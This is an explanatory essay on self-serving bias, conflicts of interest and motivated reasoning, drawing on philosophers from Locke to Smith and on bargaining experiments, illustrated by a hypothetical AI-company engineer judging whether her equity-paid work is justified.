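# Self-serving bias and conflicts of interest in judging one's own moral choices

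## Why people are thought unfit to judge their own case

Self-serving bias is the tendency to judge facts or fairness in one's own favor. Philosophers described it long before psychologists and economists began to measure it, and courts guard against it by barring judges from cases in which they have a financial stake. The same worry applies to people deciding whether their own well-paid work is morally justified. Employees of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), are a current example because some of them believe the technology they build could do enormous harm.

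### An engineer's question

A hypothetical engineer at such a company receives part of her pay as equity, meaning shares or rights to shares in her employer, which vests (becomes her own) in instalments over several years. The grant is large enough to change her life, and it gains value if the company does well. She asks herself whether she is justified in helping to build advanced AI, which she thinks could cause a catastrophe.

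Her answer depends on at least four other judgements. The first is the size of the risk. No catastrophe of this kind has happened, so she can't estimate the risk from past frequency and must weigh arguments and other people's forecasts. The second is whether her employer raises or lowers the risk. The company may do safety research that its rivals copy, but it may also push them to move faster. To compare these effects, she would have to know how the industry would look without the company, which nobody can observe. The third is the effect of her own work. If she makes training runs more reliable, she helps both the people who test models for dangerous behaviour and the people who make them more powerful, and nothing records how much of her work serves each group. The fourth is a guess about what would happen if she declined the job. The company might fill the post within a month with someone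 just as good, leave it open, or hire someone who cares less about safety.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much room this leaves for bias. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, attributes a tenth of that chance to her employer and a thousandth of the employer's effect to herself, and thinks there is an even chance that her work would go undone without her. Multiplying these figures (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.5) puts her own addition to the risk at 5 in a million. If she lowers each figure by a third, the result falls to about 1 in a million, a fifth of the first answer. A colleague would not call any one of the lower estimates unreasonable, because an informed person could easily say 6.7 per cent instead of 10, and the other three figures are at least as uncertain.

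Which beliefs are convenient for her also depends on whether her employer raises or lowers the risk from AI. If the company raises it, she benefits from believing that the risk is small and that she is easy to replace. If the company lowers it, she benefits from believing that the risk is large and that she is hard to replace, because then the job is close to a duty. An observer therefore cannot detect bias by checking whether she is gloomy or cheerful about AI. Even if she thinks the danger is grave, her beliefs may be exactly the ones that make her paid work a duty, though they may also be correct.

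### No one a judge in their own cause

An old legal maxim holds that no one should be judge in their own cause. John Locke raises this as an objection to his own argument in *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He had argued that where no government exists, everyone has the right to punish those who break the law of nature. He expected critics to reply that self-love makes people partial to themselves and their friends, and that anger makes them punish others too harshly. Locke agrees that a man unjust enough to injure his brother will hardly be just enough to condemn himself for it, and says civil government is the proper remedy. He then uses the same objection against defenders of absolute monarchy, since a king who answers to nobody also judges his own case and has power over a whole population.

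The remedy works only if another judge is available. A few pages later, Locke writes that when people have no court above them to settle whether someone has made war on them, each can only judge in his own conscience and answer for it to God. The engineer is closer to that position. A court can rule on whether she broke a contract, but no tribunal rules on whether she ought to have taken the job, so she has to judge that herself. The maxim still gives her a reason to distrust her own verdict and to seek out people who have no stake in it.

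In *The Federalist 10*, a November 1787 essay supporting the proposed American constitution, James Madison wrote that no man is allowed to judge his own case because his interest in it would "certainly bias his judgment, and, not improbably, corrupt his integrity." Madison treats the bias as certain and the corruption as only fairly likely, so on his account even an honest man can be unfit to judge his own case.

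Madison thought the argument applied even more strongly to groups. Legislators who vote on a law about private debts are themselves creditors or debtors. Landowners and manufacturers would decide differently on restricting foreign goods, and probably neither would consider only justice. He did not expect conscience to restrain a group either, because he thought moral and religious motives weaken as more people combine. He put his hope in a republic so large that no single interest could easily command a majority. A company where most of the staff hold shares is close to the opposite. Madison was writing about legislatures, and applying his point to a workplace is an inference. If it does apply, the engineer learns less than she may suppose from her colleagues' agreement.

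### Butler and Smith on self-deceit

Locke and Madison say little about how an honest person comes to judge wrongly. Joseph Butler, an Anglican clergyman and philosopher, tried to explain it in *Upon Self-Deceit*, a sermon he published in 1726. He starts from the biblical story of King David, who has committed adultery with Bathsheba and arranged her husband's murder. The prophet Nathan tells David of a rich man who took a poor man's only lamb. David, furious, sentences the rich man to death, and Nathan answers that David is the man. David could judge a stranger's conduct well, but nothing in the story suggests that he had felt any remorse for his own crimes, though nearly a year had passed.

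Butler's explanation is largely about attention. People know only what they attend to, and someone focused on his own interest will notice the smallest point in his favour and miss the plainest points on the other side. Thinking harder hardly helps him, because he is looking for reasons to justify the act to himself. Butler thought this happens most where a wrong has no exact definition. Murder and theft are exactly defined, but nobody can say in every instance where strict right ends and oppression begins, so each person decides the matter for himself and can deceive himself about it. The engineer's four estimates also lack an exact line between right and wrong. If a manager asked her to falsify a safety test, she would at least have a definite rule to apply, although, as David's case shows, people can also delude themselves about the circumstances of an obvious wrong.

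Butler thought the fault often affects only part of a person's judgment. A man may judge fairly in everything that does not touch his favourite pursuit. Critics who call him a complete fraud only confirm him in his error, because he knows that the whole charge is false and concludes that no part of it is true. Butler also doubted that the ignorance is ever complete. He compared the self-deceiver to a spendthrift who avoids looking into his finances because he knows, in a general way, that they are bad. He advised people to ask what an enemy who knew them well would single out for attack, and to examine that part of their conduct first. The engineer could probably identify hers at once. Butler recognised the reverse case too, in which concern for one's own character leads to unusually strict self-examination. A scrupulous engineer might underrate a sound argument simply because she would profit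 from it.

Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), described how people judge their own conduct by imagining an impartial spectator. Liberty Fund's *Adam Smith and our Propensity to Deceive* explains this as a sense of how someone neither for us nor against us would judge us. People try to take the spectator's view both before and after they act, and Smith thought that they usually fail both times. Beforehand, passion allows them only glimpses of how the matter looks to anyone else. Afterwards the passion has cooled, but people dislike thinking ill of themselves, so they avoid considering the unflattering circumstances. Some even revive their old resentments and persist in an injustice because they are ashamed to see that they committed it. Smith concluded that our views are "most partial when it is of most importance that they should be otherwise."

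The engineer decides again every month whether to stay in her job. Each time, she has the next instalment of shares ahead of her and a year or more of past work to defend, so both of the distortions Smith described could act on her at once.

Smith's remedy was for people to form general rules about how to act by watching how others behave in matters that don't stir their own passions. These rules later restrain them when self-love would not. A man in a rage might think his enemy's death a small compensation for a slight provocation, but a rule against such revenge, which he adopted when calm, stops him. The remedy depends on having enough settled cases. Most societies have firm rules about bribes but no comparable rule about earning shares in a company whose product one fears, so for now the engineer has little guidance of this kind.

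### Bias, conflict of interest and motivated reasoning

Modern writers use separate terms for things that Butler and Smith treated together, and even "self-serving bias" has several meanings. The economist Andrea Gallice uses it to cover people's tendencies to overestimate their own merits, acquire and interpret information in their own favour, make slanted judgements of what is fair, and inflate their claims. The engineer's case concerns slanted judgements of fact and fairness. Psychologists also use the term for a different habit, taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances.

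A conflict of interest arises when a person's private gain could sway a judgement she is supposed to make on other grounds. The standard account comes from medicine. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009) defines it as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. For a doctor, the primary interest is the patient's welfare, and secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, but *Principles* did not claim that money corrupts more than the other interests. Most secondary interests are legitimate, and they become objectionable when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision.

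By this definition, the conflict exists whether or not the money influences anyone. Saying that a doctor has one describes her situation and implies nothing about her character. The National Academies rejected, on practical grounds, the objection that people should instead look at a professional's actual motives or the quality of her decisions. Outsiders can rarely establish motives, a serious attempt would be intrusive, and people competent to assess a decision may be able to do so only after the damage has occurred. Butler was harsher, holding that self-deceit is dishonest and vicious in itself. That may be true of people who are deceiving themselves, but it does not follow that people are dishonest or vicious merely because they stand to gain.

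The definition fits some of the engineer's judgements better than others. When she reports on whether a model is safe to release, or tells a legislator that her company is careful, other people rely on her, and her equity gives her a conflict of interest in the ordinary professional sense. When she decides whether to keep the job, she has no client, and the interest that should come first is whatever she owes the people the technology could harm. Her shares could bias her judgement in both cases, but they do not prove it wrong, and how much they should lower anyone's confidence in it is a separate question.

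In motivated reasoning, wanting a conclusion can shape a person's beliefs by influencing how they search for and weigh evidence. Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) distinguished two motives. People who want to be accurate use the methods of thinking they consider most appropriate, while people who want a particular conclusion favour the methods most likely to yield it. According to the paper, people must still be able to construct seemingly reasonable justifications for what they want to believe. The engineer could not persuade herself that her company employs nobody, but she could persuade herself that it lowers the risk, because respectable arguments exist for that view, as they do for the opposite one.

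Motivated reasoning is not the only way people come to hold self-serving beliefs. An employee who hears her company's case at lunch every day and seldom hears a good critic may gradually adopt opinions that are profitable to her, even if her wishes don't influence her thinking.

### Lying, honest bias and open selfishness

Suppose the engineer tells a friend that her work makes the world safer. She may be lying to keep his good opinion, while believing that the work makes the world more dangerous. Or she may be sincere but hold the belief only because of what she stands to gain, so that she would have read the same evidence differently if she owned no shares. She might instead have told him that the work probably does harm and that she is staying for the money. That choice would be selfish, but she would be open about it and it would involve no false belief.

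Lying, sincere bias and open selfishness can look much alike from the outside, since in each case the person keeps her job and shares, but they respond to different remedies. Penalties and audits can deter a liar, who knows what she is hiding. They do little against sincere bias, because the biased person doesn't think she is hiding anything, and if asked to be honest, she will only repeat her answer with more conviction. She needs a judgement from someone without her stake. An openly selfish person needs neither remedy, because she already has the facts right. Only a better moral argument or different pay is likely to change what she does.

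In-Mind's *Fairness Judgments*, a review of psychological research, holds that genuine moral concern is most likely to shape judgements of fairness when the people judging have no personal stake. When they do have one, it says, egocentrism is likely to influence their reasoning, "presumably" without their being much aware of it. The "presumably" is sensible, because researchers can show that a judgement favours the judge's interest far more easily than they can show that the judge did not know. The line between knowing and not knowing may also be blurred, if Butler was right that self-deceivers usually keep some suspicion of the truth.

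### How researchers can tell that a stake changes a belief

If a survey found that AI engineers view AI companies more favourably than other engineers do, their equity might explain the gap. So might the fact that people who already approved of the companies were more likely to apply, or that insiders know things outsiders do not. Random assignment removes these last two explanations. An experimenter gives everyone the same file on a legal dispute and tosses a coin to decide which side each person will represent, with a bonus for doing well. Before the toss, the two groups have the same information and, on average, the same opinions. If those on the claimant's side then name a higher sum as fair, the assignment must have caused the difference, apart from chance variation whose likely size statisticians can calculate. But the assignment gives each person both a role and a chance at a bonus,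 so the experimenter needs a further comparison to separate the effect of the money from the effect of arguing a side.

These experiments usually last about an hour and involve modest sums and a question the participants had never considered. The engineer's stake is far larger and lasts for years. That could strengthen her bias, or her knowledge and the seriousness of the subject could make her more careful. The laboratory result alone does not show which.

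Field data come from people with real money and real duties, but because those people chose their positions, the data are weaker evidence of cause. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) combines negotiation experiments with a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. When the two agree, the experiments provide evidence of cause and the field study shows that the pattern also occurs outside the laboratory. Researchers can also look for events, such as a sudden rise in a share price, that change what people stand to gain without changing who they are.

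Surveys can measure how common a belief is and whether people think money affects them or their colleagues, but they cannot count biases that respondents have not noticed. Personal testimony adds details that data sets lack, such as which argument convinced someone and whether a vesting date affected the decision. But the people who speak publicly are not a random sample, and those who left a company have a decision to justify, just as those who stayed do. Because AI companies do not assign equity at random, any claim that shares have changed what their engineers believe has to combine weaker evidence from inside the industry with experiments on other people.

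## Theories of how money can change a moral judgement

An experiment can show that a financial stake changed someone's belief without showing how. Psychologists and economists have proposed several mechanisms but disagree about whether the change requires the person to want anything.

### Finding reasons for a welcome conclusion

Epley and Gilovich (2016) argue in *The Mechanics of Motivated Reasoning* that people reason their way to the beliefs they want rather than simply adopting them. On Kunda's account, they search memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want, and may combine these into new theories. A student who hopes to do well at university, for example, recalls more of her successes than her failures, and perhaps works out why someone with her personality tends to succeed. She thinks she has been objective, but doesn't notice that she consulted only part of what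 she knows, or that she might have justified the opposite conclusion if she had wanted to.

Plausibility limits how far this can go. In one study that Kunda describes, people read an article about caffeine and disease. Heavy coffee drinkers were less persuaded when it linked caffeine to disease, and light drinkers when it linked caffeine to protection from disease. The readers with something to fear also listed fewer strengths in the research methods. But they could still tell the stronger parts of the methods from the weaker ones, and just gave the strong parts less credit than other readers did.

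The psychologist Thomas Gilovich described the double standard as two questions. When people like a claim, they ask "can I believe this?", and they can nearly always find some supporting evidence. When they dislike it, they ask "must I believe this?", and nearly all evidence has some flaw that lets them answer no.

Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, tested this idea with a logic puzzle that most people fail. They gave 44 students a questionnaire and told them whether they were high or low in "emotional lability", roughly how strong and changeable their emotions were. Each student then saw four cards representing men from an earlier study, with a man's emotional type on one side and whether he died early or late on the other. The visible sides read "low", "high", "early death" and "late death". The students had to choose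 two cards to turn over to test the hypothesis that everyone of one type had died early. If that type was low lability, the correct cards were "low" and "late death", since only those could reveal a counterexample. People usually overlook the "late death" card. When the hypothesis was about the students' own type, 11 of 24 chose correctly, compared with 2 of 20 when it was about the other type.

These students reasoned better when a claim was unwelcome, which makes this kind of bias hard to catch. The engineer from the previous section might dislike an argument for resigning and find real faults in it. A friend who checked each of her objections would find nothing wrong. To notice the bias, he would have to ask whether she had looked as hard for faults in the argument for staying.

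### The price of bending a belief

In *Fair Shares* (2000), the economist James Konow modelled a person who divides money between herself and someone else. She has a view of the fair split, the one she would give if she had nothing at stake, but she would like more than her fair share. Taking more than she believes is fair creates cognitive dissonance, an unpleasant tension between things a person wants or believes. She can reduce it by taking less, or by persuading herself that a larger share is fair. Persuading herself takes effort, because she must find arguments, and she dislikes rationalising.

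Konow used general functions. Here is a simplified version, with invented numbers to follow:

U = x − a(x − φ)² − b(φ − η)²

In this formula, x is what she takes out of 100 units of money, φ is what she believes is fair, and η is what is fair in her detached view. a measures how much it troubles her to take more than she believes fair, and b measures how hard it is for her to bend that belief. U is how well off she is after this discomfort and difficulty are subtracted. Because the gaps are squared, large departures lower U disproportionately more than small ones.

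She takes money until one more unit, worth 1, adds an equal amount of guilt, 2a(x − φ), so x − φ = 1/(2a). She raises her belief about what is fair until the resulting reduction in guilt, also 1 at that point, equals the extra penalty for distorting the belief, 2b(φ − η), so φ − η = 1/(2b).

Suppose η is 50 and both a and b are 0.05. Each gap is then 10, so she believes 60 is fair and takes 70, which is 20 more than her fair share. Half of the excess is open selfishness, since she knows she is taking more than she should, and half is self-deception.

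Now suppose the facts are more ambiguous, so that arguments for a larger share are easier to find and b falls by half, to 0.025. The gap between what she believes is fair and what is fair doubles to 20, while the gap between what she takes and what she believes is fair stays at 10. She now believes 70 is fair and takes 80. Guilt still lowers U by 5, so she takes more without feeling guiltier. Bending her belief lowers U by 10 instead of 5, because she bends it twice as far, but the extra money outweighs this and U rises from 60 to 65.

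The simplified version doesn't reproduce one of Konow's results because it counts every unit of money as equally valuable, whereas he assumed that each further unit is worth less than the last. Under his assumption, people who mind unfairness more will take less but deceive themselves more, because they still want the money they hold back from taking, and believing that a larger share is fair eases the conflict. If this carries over to the engineer's case, her conscience may restrain what she does but also give her a stronger motive to believe that the work is safe, which she would have no need to believe if she didn't care about the harm.

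Konow tested the model on students who folded letters and put them in envelopes. In the most revealing version, both members of a pair finished ten letters, but he credited one with 55 to 75 cents a letter and the other with 25 to 45, and told them that the difference was arbitrary. Students with no stake ignored the difference and on average gave the person with the higher credit 51 per cent of the pair's money. Students who had the higher credit themselves and controlled the split took 59 per cent. He then paid the same students a flat fee to divide the earnings of two strangers with the same unequal credits. If they had only been greedy, they would have split this money evenly. On average they gave the stranger with the higher credit 56 per cent, which suggests that some had come to think a higher credit deserved a larger share. One wrote, "For some reason I believed that I was getting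 more money for a reason."

Among the students who took more than half and whose choices fitted the model, Konow attributed 57 per cent of the unfairness to self-deception. His percentages imply that this group had only 17 students, so the figure is rough. It could be too high if some of them favoured the stranger to look consistent to the experimenter. Konow thought it was more likely too low, partly because almost a quarter of the unfair students said they doubted that the other person existed. That doubt may have been a convenient belief, and his measure could not detect it.

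Fairness was about as clear as it gets in this experiment, since both people had done the same work. The engineer's risk estimates are much vaguer. If the model applies to them, she should find it easier to distort her beliefs than the students did.

### Beliefs that persuade other people

Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, argue that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. Conscious liars may give themselves away, and lying is mentally tiring. People who believe their own story avoid both problems.

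On this theory, the engineer's convenient beliefs would serve less to comfort her than to help her convince others, such as friends, recruits or legislators. The beliefs should be strongest when her listeners are suspicious and good at spotting a lie. If nobody asked her to justify the job, she would have much less reason to deceive herself about it. When von Hippel and Trivers wrote, however, most of the evidence concerned what happens inside one person's head, and few studies had tested whether self-deceivers are better at fooling others.

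### Beliefs held for comfort, self-image or motivation

Economists usually assume that people value beliefs only for the good decisions they lead to. In *Mindful Economics*, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) assume that people also value beliefs in themselves. A belief can calm someone's fears, support her good opinion of herself, or keep her working at something difficult, but it harms her later if it leads her into a mistake. People protect such beliefs by avoiding information or failing to absorb bad news. They can also do things that they later take as proof of their good character, as the engineer might if she volunteered for a safety project.

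Memory helps people deceive themselves. In one experiment that Bénabou and Tirole cite, people answered four questions from an intelligence test. Two months later, researchers showed them the same questions mixed with two new ones and paid them to recall their answers. For the questions they had never seen, 56 per cent of people "remembered" giving a correct answer and 9 per cent a wrong one. There is also some experimental evidence that people deceive themselves by avoiding information. *Do I Really Want to Know?* reports that people were less generous when they could choose not to learn how their decision affected a partner, and that measures of cognitive dissonance helped explain who chose not to know.

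Bénabou and Tirole expect the distortion to grow with the amount a person has tied up in an asset that she can't easily sell and that would lose value after bad news, such as unvested shares. They also expect more distortion when a mistake does the individual little harm. The engineer's private opinion about the chance of a catastrophe hardly changes that chance, so an error may harm her very little, however much it harms everyone else. Intelligence might not protect her either. In studies they cite, people who scored highest on tests of numeracy and reflective thinking made fewer self-serving errors on neutral questions but more on politically charged ones, such as climate change.

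The theory also explains how denial could spread through a company. Suppose a project will go badly wrong if certain warnings are true. The more an employee's colleagues ignore the warnings, the worse off she will be if the warnings are right, and the more painful it becomes for her to accept them. Bénabou and Tirole expect denial to spread this way when members of a group share a common fate, have few ways out, and face a rare but severe disaster. They compare it to the culture that investigators found at NASA after the loss of two space shuttles. The same organisation could also become realistic, since each person finds the facts easier to face when her colleagues are acting on them.

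An AI company meets some of these conditions. Its staff may share a large financial stake, and the disaster some of them fear has never happened. Employees can usually find other jobs, which should weaken the effect, although resigning would not protect anyone from a global catastrophe. Nobody can tell from the model alone which of the two states a particular company is in.

### Bias without any wish

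Critics in the 1970s argued that psychologists could explain self-serving conclusions without motives. Kunda recounts that these critics could reinterpret all the research of the time by supposing that people found some conclusions more plausible because of what they already believed. For example, a heavy coffee drinker might doubt that caffeine is harmful because she knows many healthy people who drink coffee, and she would doubt it just as much if she were about to give up coffee herself.

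Kunda conceded that this explanation could fit many individual studies, including those that compared groups who might already have held different beliefs. Her best evidence against it as a general theory came from experiments on cognitive dissonance. People who freely agree to speak against their own opinion often shift their opinion towards what they said. This change disappeared when researchers gave them a tranquilliser, and shrank when they blamed their tension on something else, such as a pill. Prior beliefs alone can't explain why the change depends on feeling tense. These experiments are good evidence that motives can bias beliefs, but an outsider still can't assume that a motive shaped a particular employee's opinion.

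### Where the predictions differ

The table compares what each theory predicts when one condition changes. Some predictions appear in the works themselves, and others are inferences from their assumptions.

| Explanation | The evidence is more ambiguous | The person has more to gain from one answer | She learns of her stake only after judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| She needs reasons for a conclusion she wants | More bias, because reasons are easier to find | More bias, up to the limit of what she finds plausible | Less bias, because she read the evidence without the wish |
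| She pays a cost for bending her view of what is fair | More bias, with no more guilt | More bias and more guilt | Less bias, if her earlier verdict makes the belief harder to bend |
| Her belief helps her to deceive others | More bias, because others can't easily refute her | More bias, if she gains by persuading someone | Bias can still appear if she then has someone to persuade |
| Her belief gives comfort, self-image or motivation | More bias | More bias | Bias can still appear, through forgetting or reinterpretation |
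| She has no motive, only different information or habits of thought | Her background matters more, whichever way it points | No change, if she sees and attends to the same evidence | No change |

Ambiguity does little to separate the theories, because both wishes and prior beliefs can affect how people answer a vague question. The size of the stake is more informative if researchers distinguish two kinds of reward. Paying people for accuracy gives them a reason to be careful, but if they earn more when a particular answer turns out to be true, they have a reason to hope for that answer. If researchers assign the second kind of payment at random and beliefs shift, that hope is the likely cause.

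The simplified model also separates the effect of a larger stake from that of ambiguity. Suppose that b is again 0.05 but each unit of money is worth twice as much to the person. Both gaps double, so she believes 70 is fair and takes 90, and her guilt rises from 5 units to 20. On these assumptions, ambiguity and a larger stake both lead her to take more, but only the larger stake increases her guilt.

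Timing may be the most useful test. In studies that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgement to others reasoned more carefully, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence. If the desire for a particular answer works the same way, it should bias people most while they are reading. Researchers have therefore varied when people learn which side of a dispute they are on, and when they learn which answer will pay them. If someone's belief changes after she learns of her stake, with no new evidence, the change is hard to explain without a motive. If only people who knew their role beforehand show a bias, the cause is less clear, since the task of arguing a side could also explain it.

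The engineer can't know what she would think now if she had no shares, but she may have written down her view of the risk before the company approached her. That record would be the closest thing she has to a judgement made without the stake. If she has since become more favourable to the company, the change wouldn't prove that she is biased, because she may have learned something on the job. She could still ask what new evidence would explain the change, and whether the same evidence would have persuaded her when she had no shares.

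## Bargaining experiments on what people think is fair

In 1979 the psychologists David Messick and Keith Sentis asked people what someone should earn for ten hours of work if another person had received $25 for seven hours at the same task. The average answer was $35.24 when people imagined that they had worked the ten hours themselves, and $30.29 when they imagined that they had worked the seven.

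Each average lies near a rule that many people would accept. At the same hourly rate, ten hours would earn $35.71, while equal pay would give each worker $25. The lower answer, $30.29, is almost halfway between them. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, report Messick and Sentis's suggestion that people who have done less work tend to favour equal pay, while those who have done more favour pay in proportion to work. Both rules are defensible, so people could favour themselves without saying anything plainly false. But the questionnaire was about imaginary work, and nobody earned more by giving a particular answer.

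Thompson and Loewenstein describe an earlier experiment in which Van Avermaet used real money. People filled in a questionnaire and heard how long another person had spent on it and how many sections that person had finished. Each then received $7 in change and an envelope addressed to the other person, with instructions to take their own share and send the rest. Those who had worked twice as long and finished twice as many sections kept $4.68, almost exactly the two-thirds that payment by output would give them. Those who had worked half as long and finished half as many sections kept $3.33, which was close to an even split, although payment by output would have given them $2.33. Van Avermaet had not asked anyone to take a fair share, so some of them may simply have wanted the money.

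### A wage dispute between students

When two rules of fairness conflict, two people can fail to reach a deal that would benefit them both. In an experiment by Roth and Murnighan, two people had to agree on how to divide 100 lottery tickets, each giving its holder a one per cent chance of winning a prize. One person's prize was $20 and the other's was $5. The person with the $20 prize argued for 50 tickets each. The person with the $5 prize wanted 80 tickets, which would give both of them expected winnings of $4. Pairs failed to agree more often when the person with the smaller prize knew both amounts than when that person did not.

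Thompson and Loewenstein tested whether this kind of disagreement prolongs disputes. They had 21 pairs of business students negotiate a wage at a small steel firm, with one student acting for the union and the other for management. Both read the same five-page description. Before bargaining, each wrote down what a neutral third party would consider a fair wage. The union side's answers averaged $10.61 an hour and the management side's $10.46. The students then exchanged written offers once per simulated day, and a strike began after two days without agreement.

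Each dollar added to the wage was worth $4 million to the union and cost management $5 million, so the 15-cent gap was worth $600,000 to the union and $750,000 to management. A strike of D days cost the union $50,000 × D + $5,000 × D², and cost management $100,000 × D + $15,000 × D². The average strike lasted 7.4 days. Even a seven-day strike would have cost the union $595,000, about as much as the gap was worth to it, and management $1,435,000, nearly twice what the gap was worth to it.

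The further apart a pair's ideas of a fair wage were, the longer their strike tended to last. In a second experiment, Thompson and Loewenstein found that giving people more background information made their views of fairness more one-sided. People remembered more of the facts that favoured their own side, and those with the most one-sided memories also had the most one-sided views of fairness. If the same holds for the engineer, her years of inside knowledge may not correct a biased view, because they give her more facts to choose from.

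These results do not show that biased views caused the strikes. A combative student might both name an extreme wage and refuse to compromise, without one causing the other.

### The motorcycle case

In *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining*, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1993) used a lawsuit that several later experiments reused. A motorcyclist sues the driver of a car for $100,000 after a collision. The researchers assigned one student to be the plaintiff and another the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony, adapted from a real Texas case, and knew that the other had the same pages. The researchers had also given the testimony to a Texas judge, who decided on an award, but the students did not know what it was.

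Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describes the procedure. Before negotiating, each student privately named a settlement that a neutral third party would consider fair and guessed what the judge had awarded. A guess within $5,000 of the actual award earned a $1 bonus. The defendant then received $10 to bargain with, and every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in cash. The pair had 30 minutes, divided into six rounds. In each round, both wrote down a bid at the same time. If the bids overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint. If not, each side owed $5,000 in legal fees and they tried again. If all six rounds failed, the judge's award applied and each side paid $25,000 in fees.

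The judge had awarded $30,560. If a pair never settled, the plaintiff kept $5,560 and the defendant $44,440, because simulated legal fees took half of the $100,000.

Under these rules, the two sides could disagree considerably about the likely award and still both prefer to settle. Suppose the plaintiff expects an award of P and the defendant expects one of D. If bargaining fails, the plaintiff expects to end up with P − $25,000, and the defendant expects to pay D + $25,000. In the first round, some settlement would look better to both as long as P − D is less than $50,000. Each failed round shrinks this margin by $10,000, because settling later can't recover the fees already owed. By the sixth round no fees are left to save, and a plaintiff who expects a larger award than the defendant does has no financial reason to settle.

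Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) report in *Creating Convergence* that, across the group's experiments with this case, plaintiffs' guesses about the judge's ruling were on average almost twice as high as defendants'. The students had no tactical reason to skew these guesses, since only accuracy earned the bonus. But Engel and Glöckner (2012), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, point out that the $1 bonus was small compared with the $10 at stake in the negotiation. They also note that in the 1993 study roles had less influence on the guesses than on the judgements of a fair settlement. This may be because the ruling already existed, so a guess about it could be factually wrong, unlike a view about fairness.

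### Learning one's side before or after reading

The 1993 experiment left open the possibility that stubborn people both make extreme guesses and refuse to settle. Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer addressed this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) by changing when participants learned their roles. One group learned their roles first, then read the papers, made their two judgements and negotiated. The other group read the papers and made both judgements before learning their roles, just before the negotiation.

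Students who learned their roles only after reading and judging the case showed no self-serving bias, since they had no side to favour yet, and they settled more often. During the bargaining, both groups had the same papers, the same roles and the same money at stake. If the roles alone had made people stubborn, both groups should have reached deadlock equally often. They differed only in whether they had read and judged the case with a side in mind, which suggests that much of the bias that hindered settlement formed while they were reading. Autor notes that once the researchers allowed for differences in what people believed, the timing of the roles no longer seemed to affect whether they settled.

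The students could have revised their opinions after learning their roles, but the settlements suggest that most changed them little or not at all. The researchers had expected this, reasoning that people find it easier to read in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. Writing the estimate down may have made it harder to change. If this explanation is right, the experiment supports Kunda's account of a biased search for reasons and Konow's assumption that distorting a belief takes effort. It fits less well with the idea that people readily adjust their beliefs after the fact, though half an hour may be too short for forgetting and reinterpretation to have an effect.

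Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment with participants bargaining in a computer laboratory. As in 1995, participants who knew their roles before reading the case settled less often, but the effect was much smaller. A Bayesian analysis, which calculates how much new data should change confidence in each hypothesis, shifted most of the credibility to the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner call the replication successful and attribute the Bayesian result to the small effect they observed under tightly controlled conditions.

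Whether that is the right word depends on what one wanted to replicate. The effect was in the same direction but smaller, so anyone who quotes the 1995 result as a measure of how badly a role distorts judgement is probably overstating the distortion. The Bayesian result is also compatible with a small real effect. If the test compares no effect with an effect as large as the original, it can favour no effect even when a much smaller one exists.

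Hippel and Hoeppner also estimated that a self-serving weighing of the legal arguments could account for all of the fall in settlements. This fits the biased-reading explanation, but the researchers did not randomly assign how people weighed the arguments. In the 1995 version, participants rated eight arguments for each side only after the negotiation. If the replication kept that order, some of the ratings may reflect how the bargaining went.

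### Teachers' pay in Pennsylvania

Students bargaining over a few dollars might behave differently from people who negotiate for a living. Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996), in *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, therefore surveyed union and school board representatives who negotiated teachers' contracts in Pennsylvania. Each side in these negotiations can cite what teachers earn in comparable districts, but there is no set rule for which districts count as comparable. A district might resemble one neighbour in size and another in wealth.

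The researchers asked unions and school boards which districts they considered comparable and looked up the salaries there. Teachers earned more in the districts that unions listed than in those that school boards listed. Strikes were more common where the two lists were further apart in pay.

Autor raises several doubts about this evidence. The representatives may have named districts for tactical reasons without believing those districts were the best comparisons. A third factor could also explain both results. For example, a long history of hostility between a union and a board might lead each to pick extreme comparisons and also make a strike more likely. The motorcycle experiments largely avoid these problems, and the behaviour of the experienced negotiators in *Choosing the Wrong Pond* is consistent with their results.

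The engineer also has to choose what to compare her company with. It will look careful next to its most reckless rival but careless next to a hospital or an aircraft manufacturer. Nobody has tested which comparisons AI employees choose, but they have the same kind of freedom to choose that the negotiators had.

### Listing the weaknesses in one's own case

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff tried to remove the bias. They gave the motorcycle case to 98 business students at the Universities of Chicago and Pennsylvania, whose results counted towards their grades in a negotiation class. After reading the case papers, half of the pairs read a short note saying that disputants don't always think carefully about the weaknesses in their own case and are then surprised by the judge's ruling. The note asked the students to write down the weaknesses in theirs.

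| | No note (26 pairs) | Listed own weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs who failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between the plaintiff's and defendant's guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average rounds needed | 4.08 | 2.39 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The percentages correspond to nine failures among 26 pairs and one among 23. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain with so few pairs. Babcock and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that people who considered their own weaknesses showed no self-serving bias, because the margin of error around the $4,676 gap includes a true gap of about $16,000.

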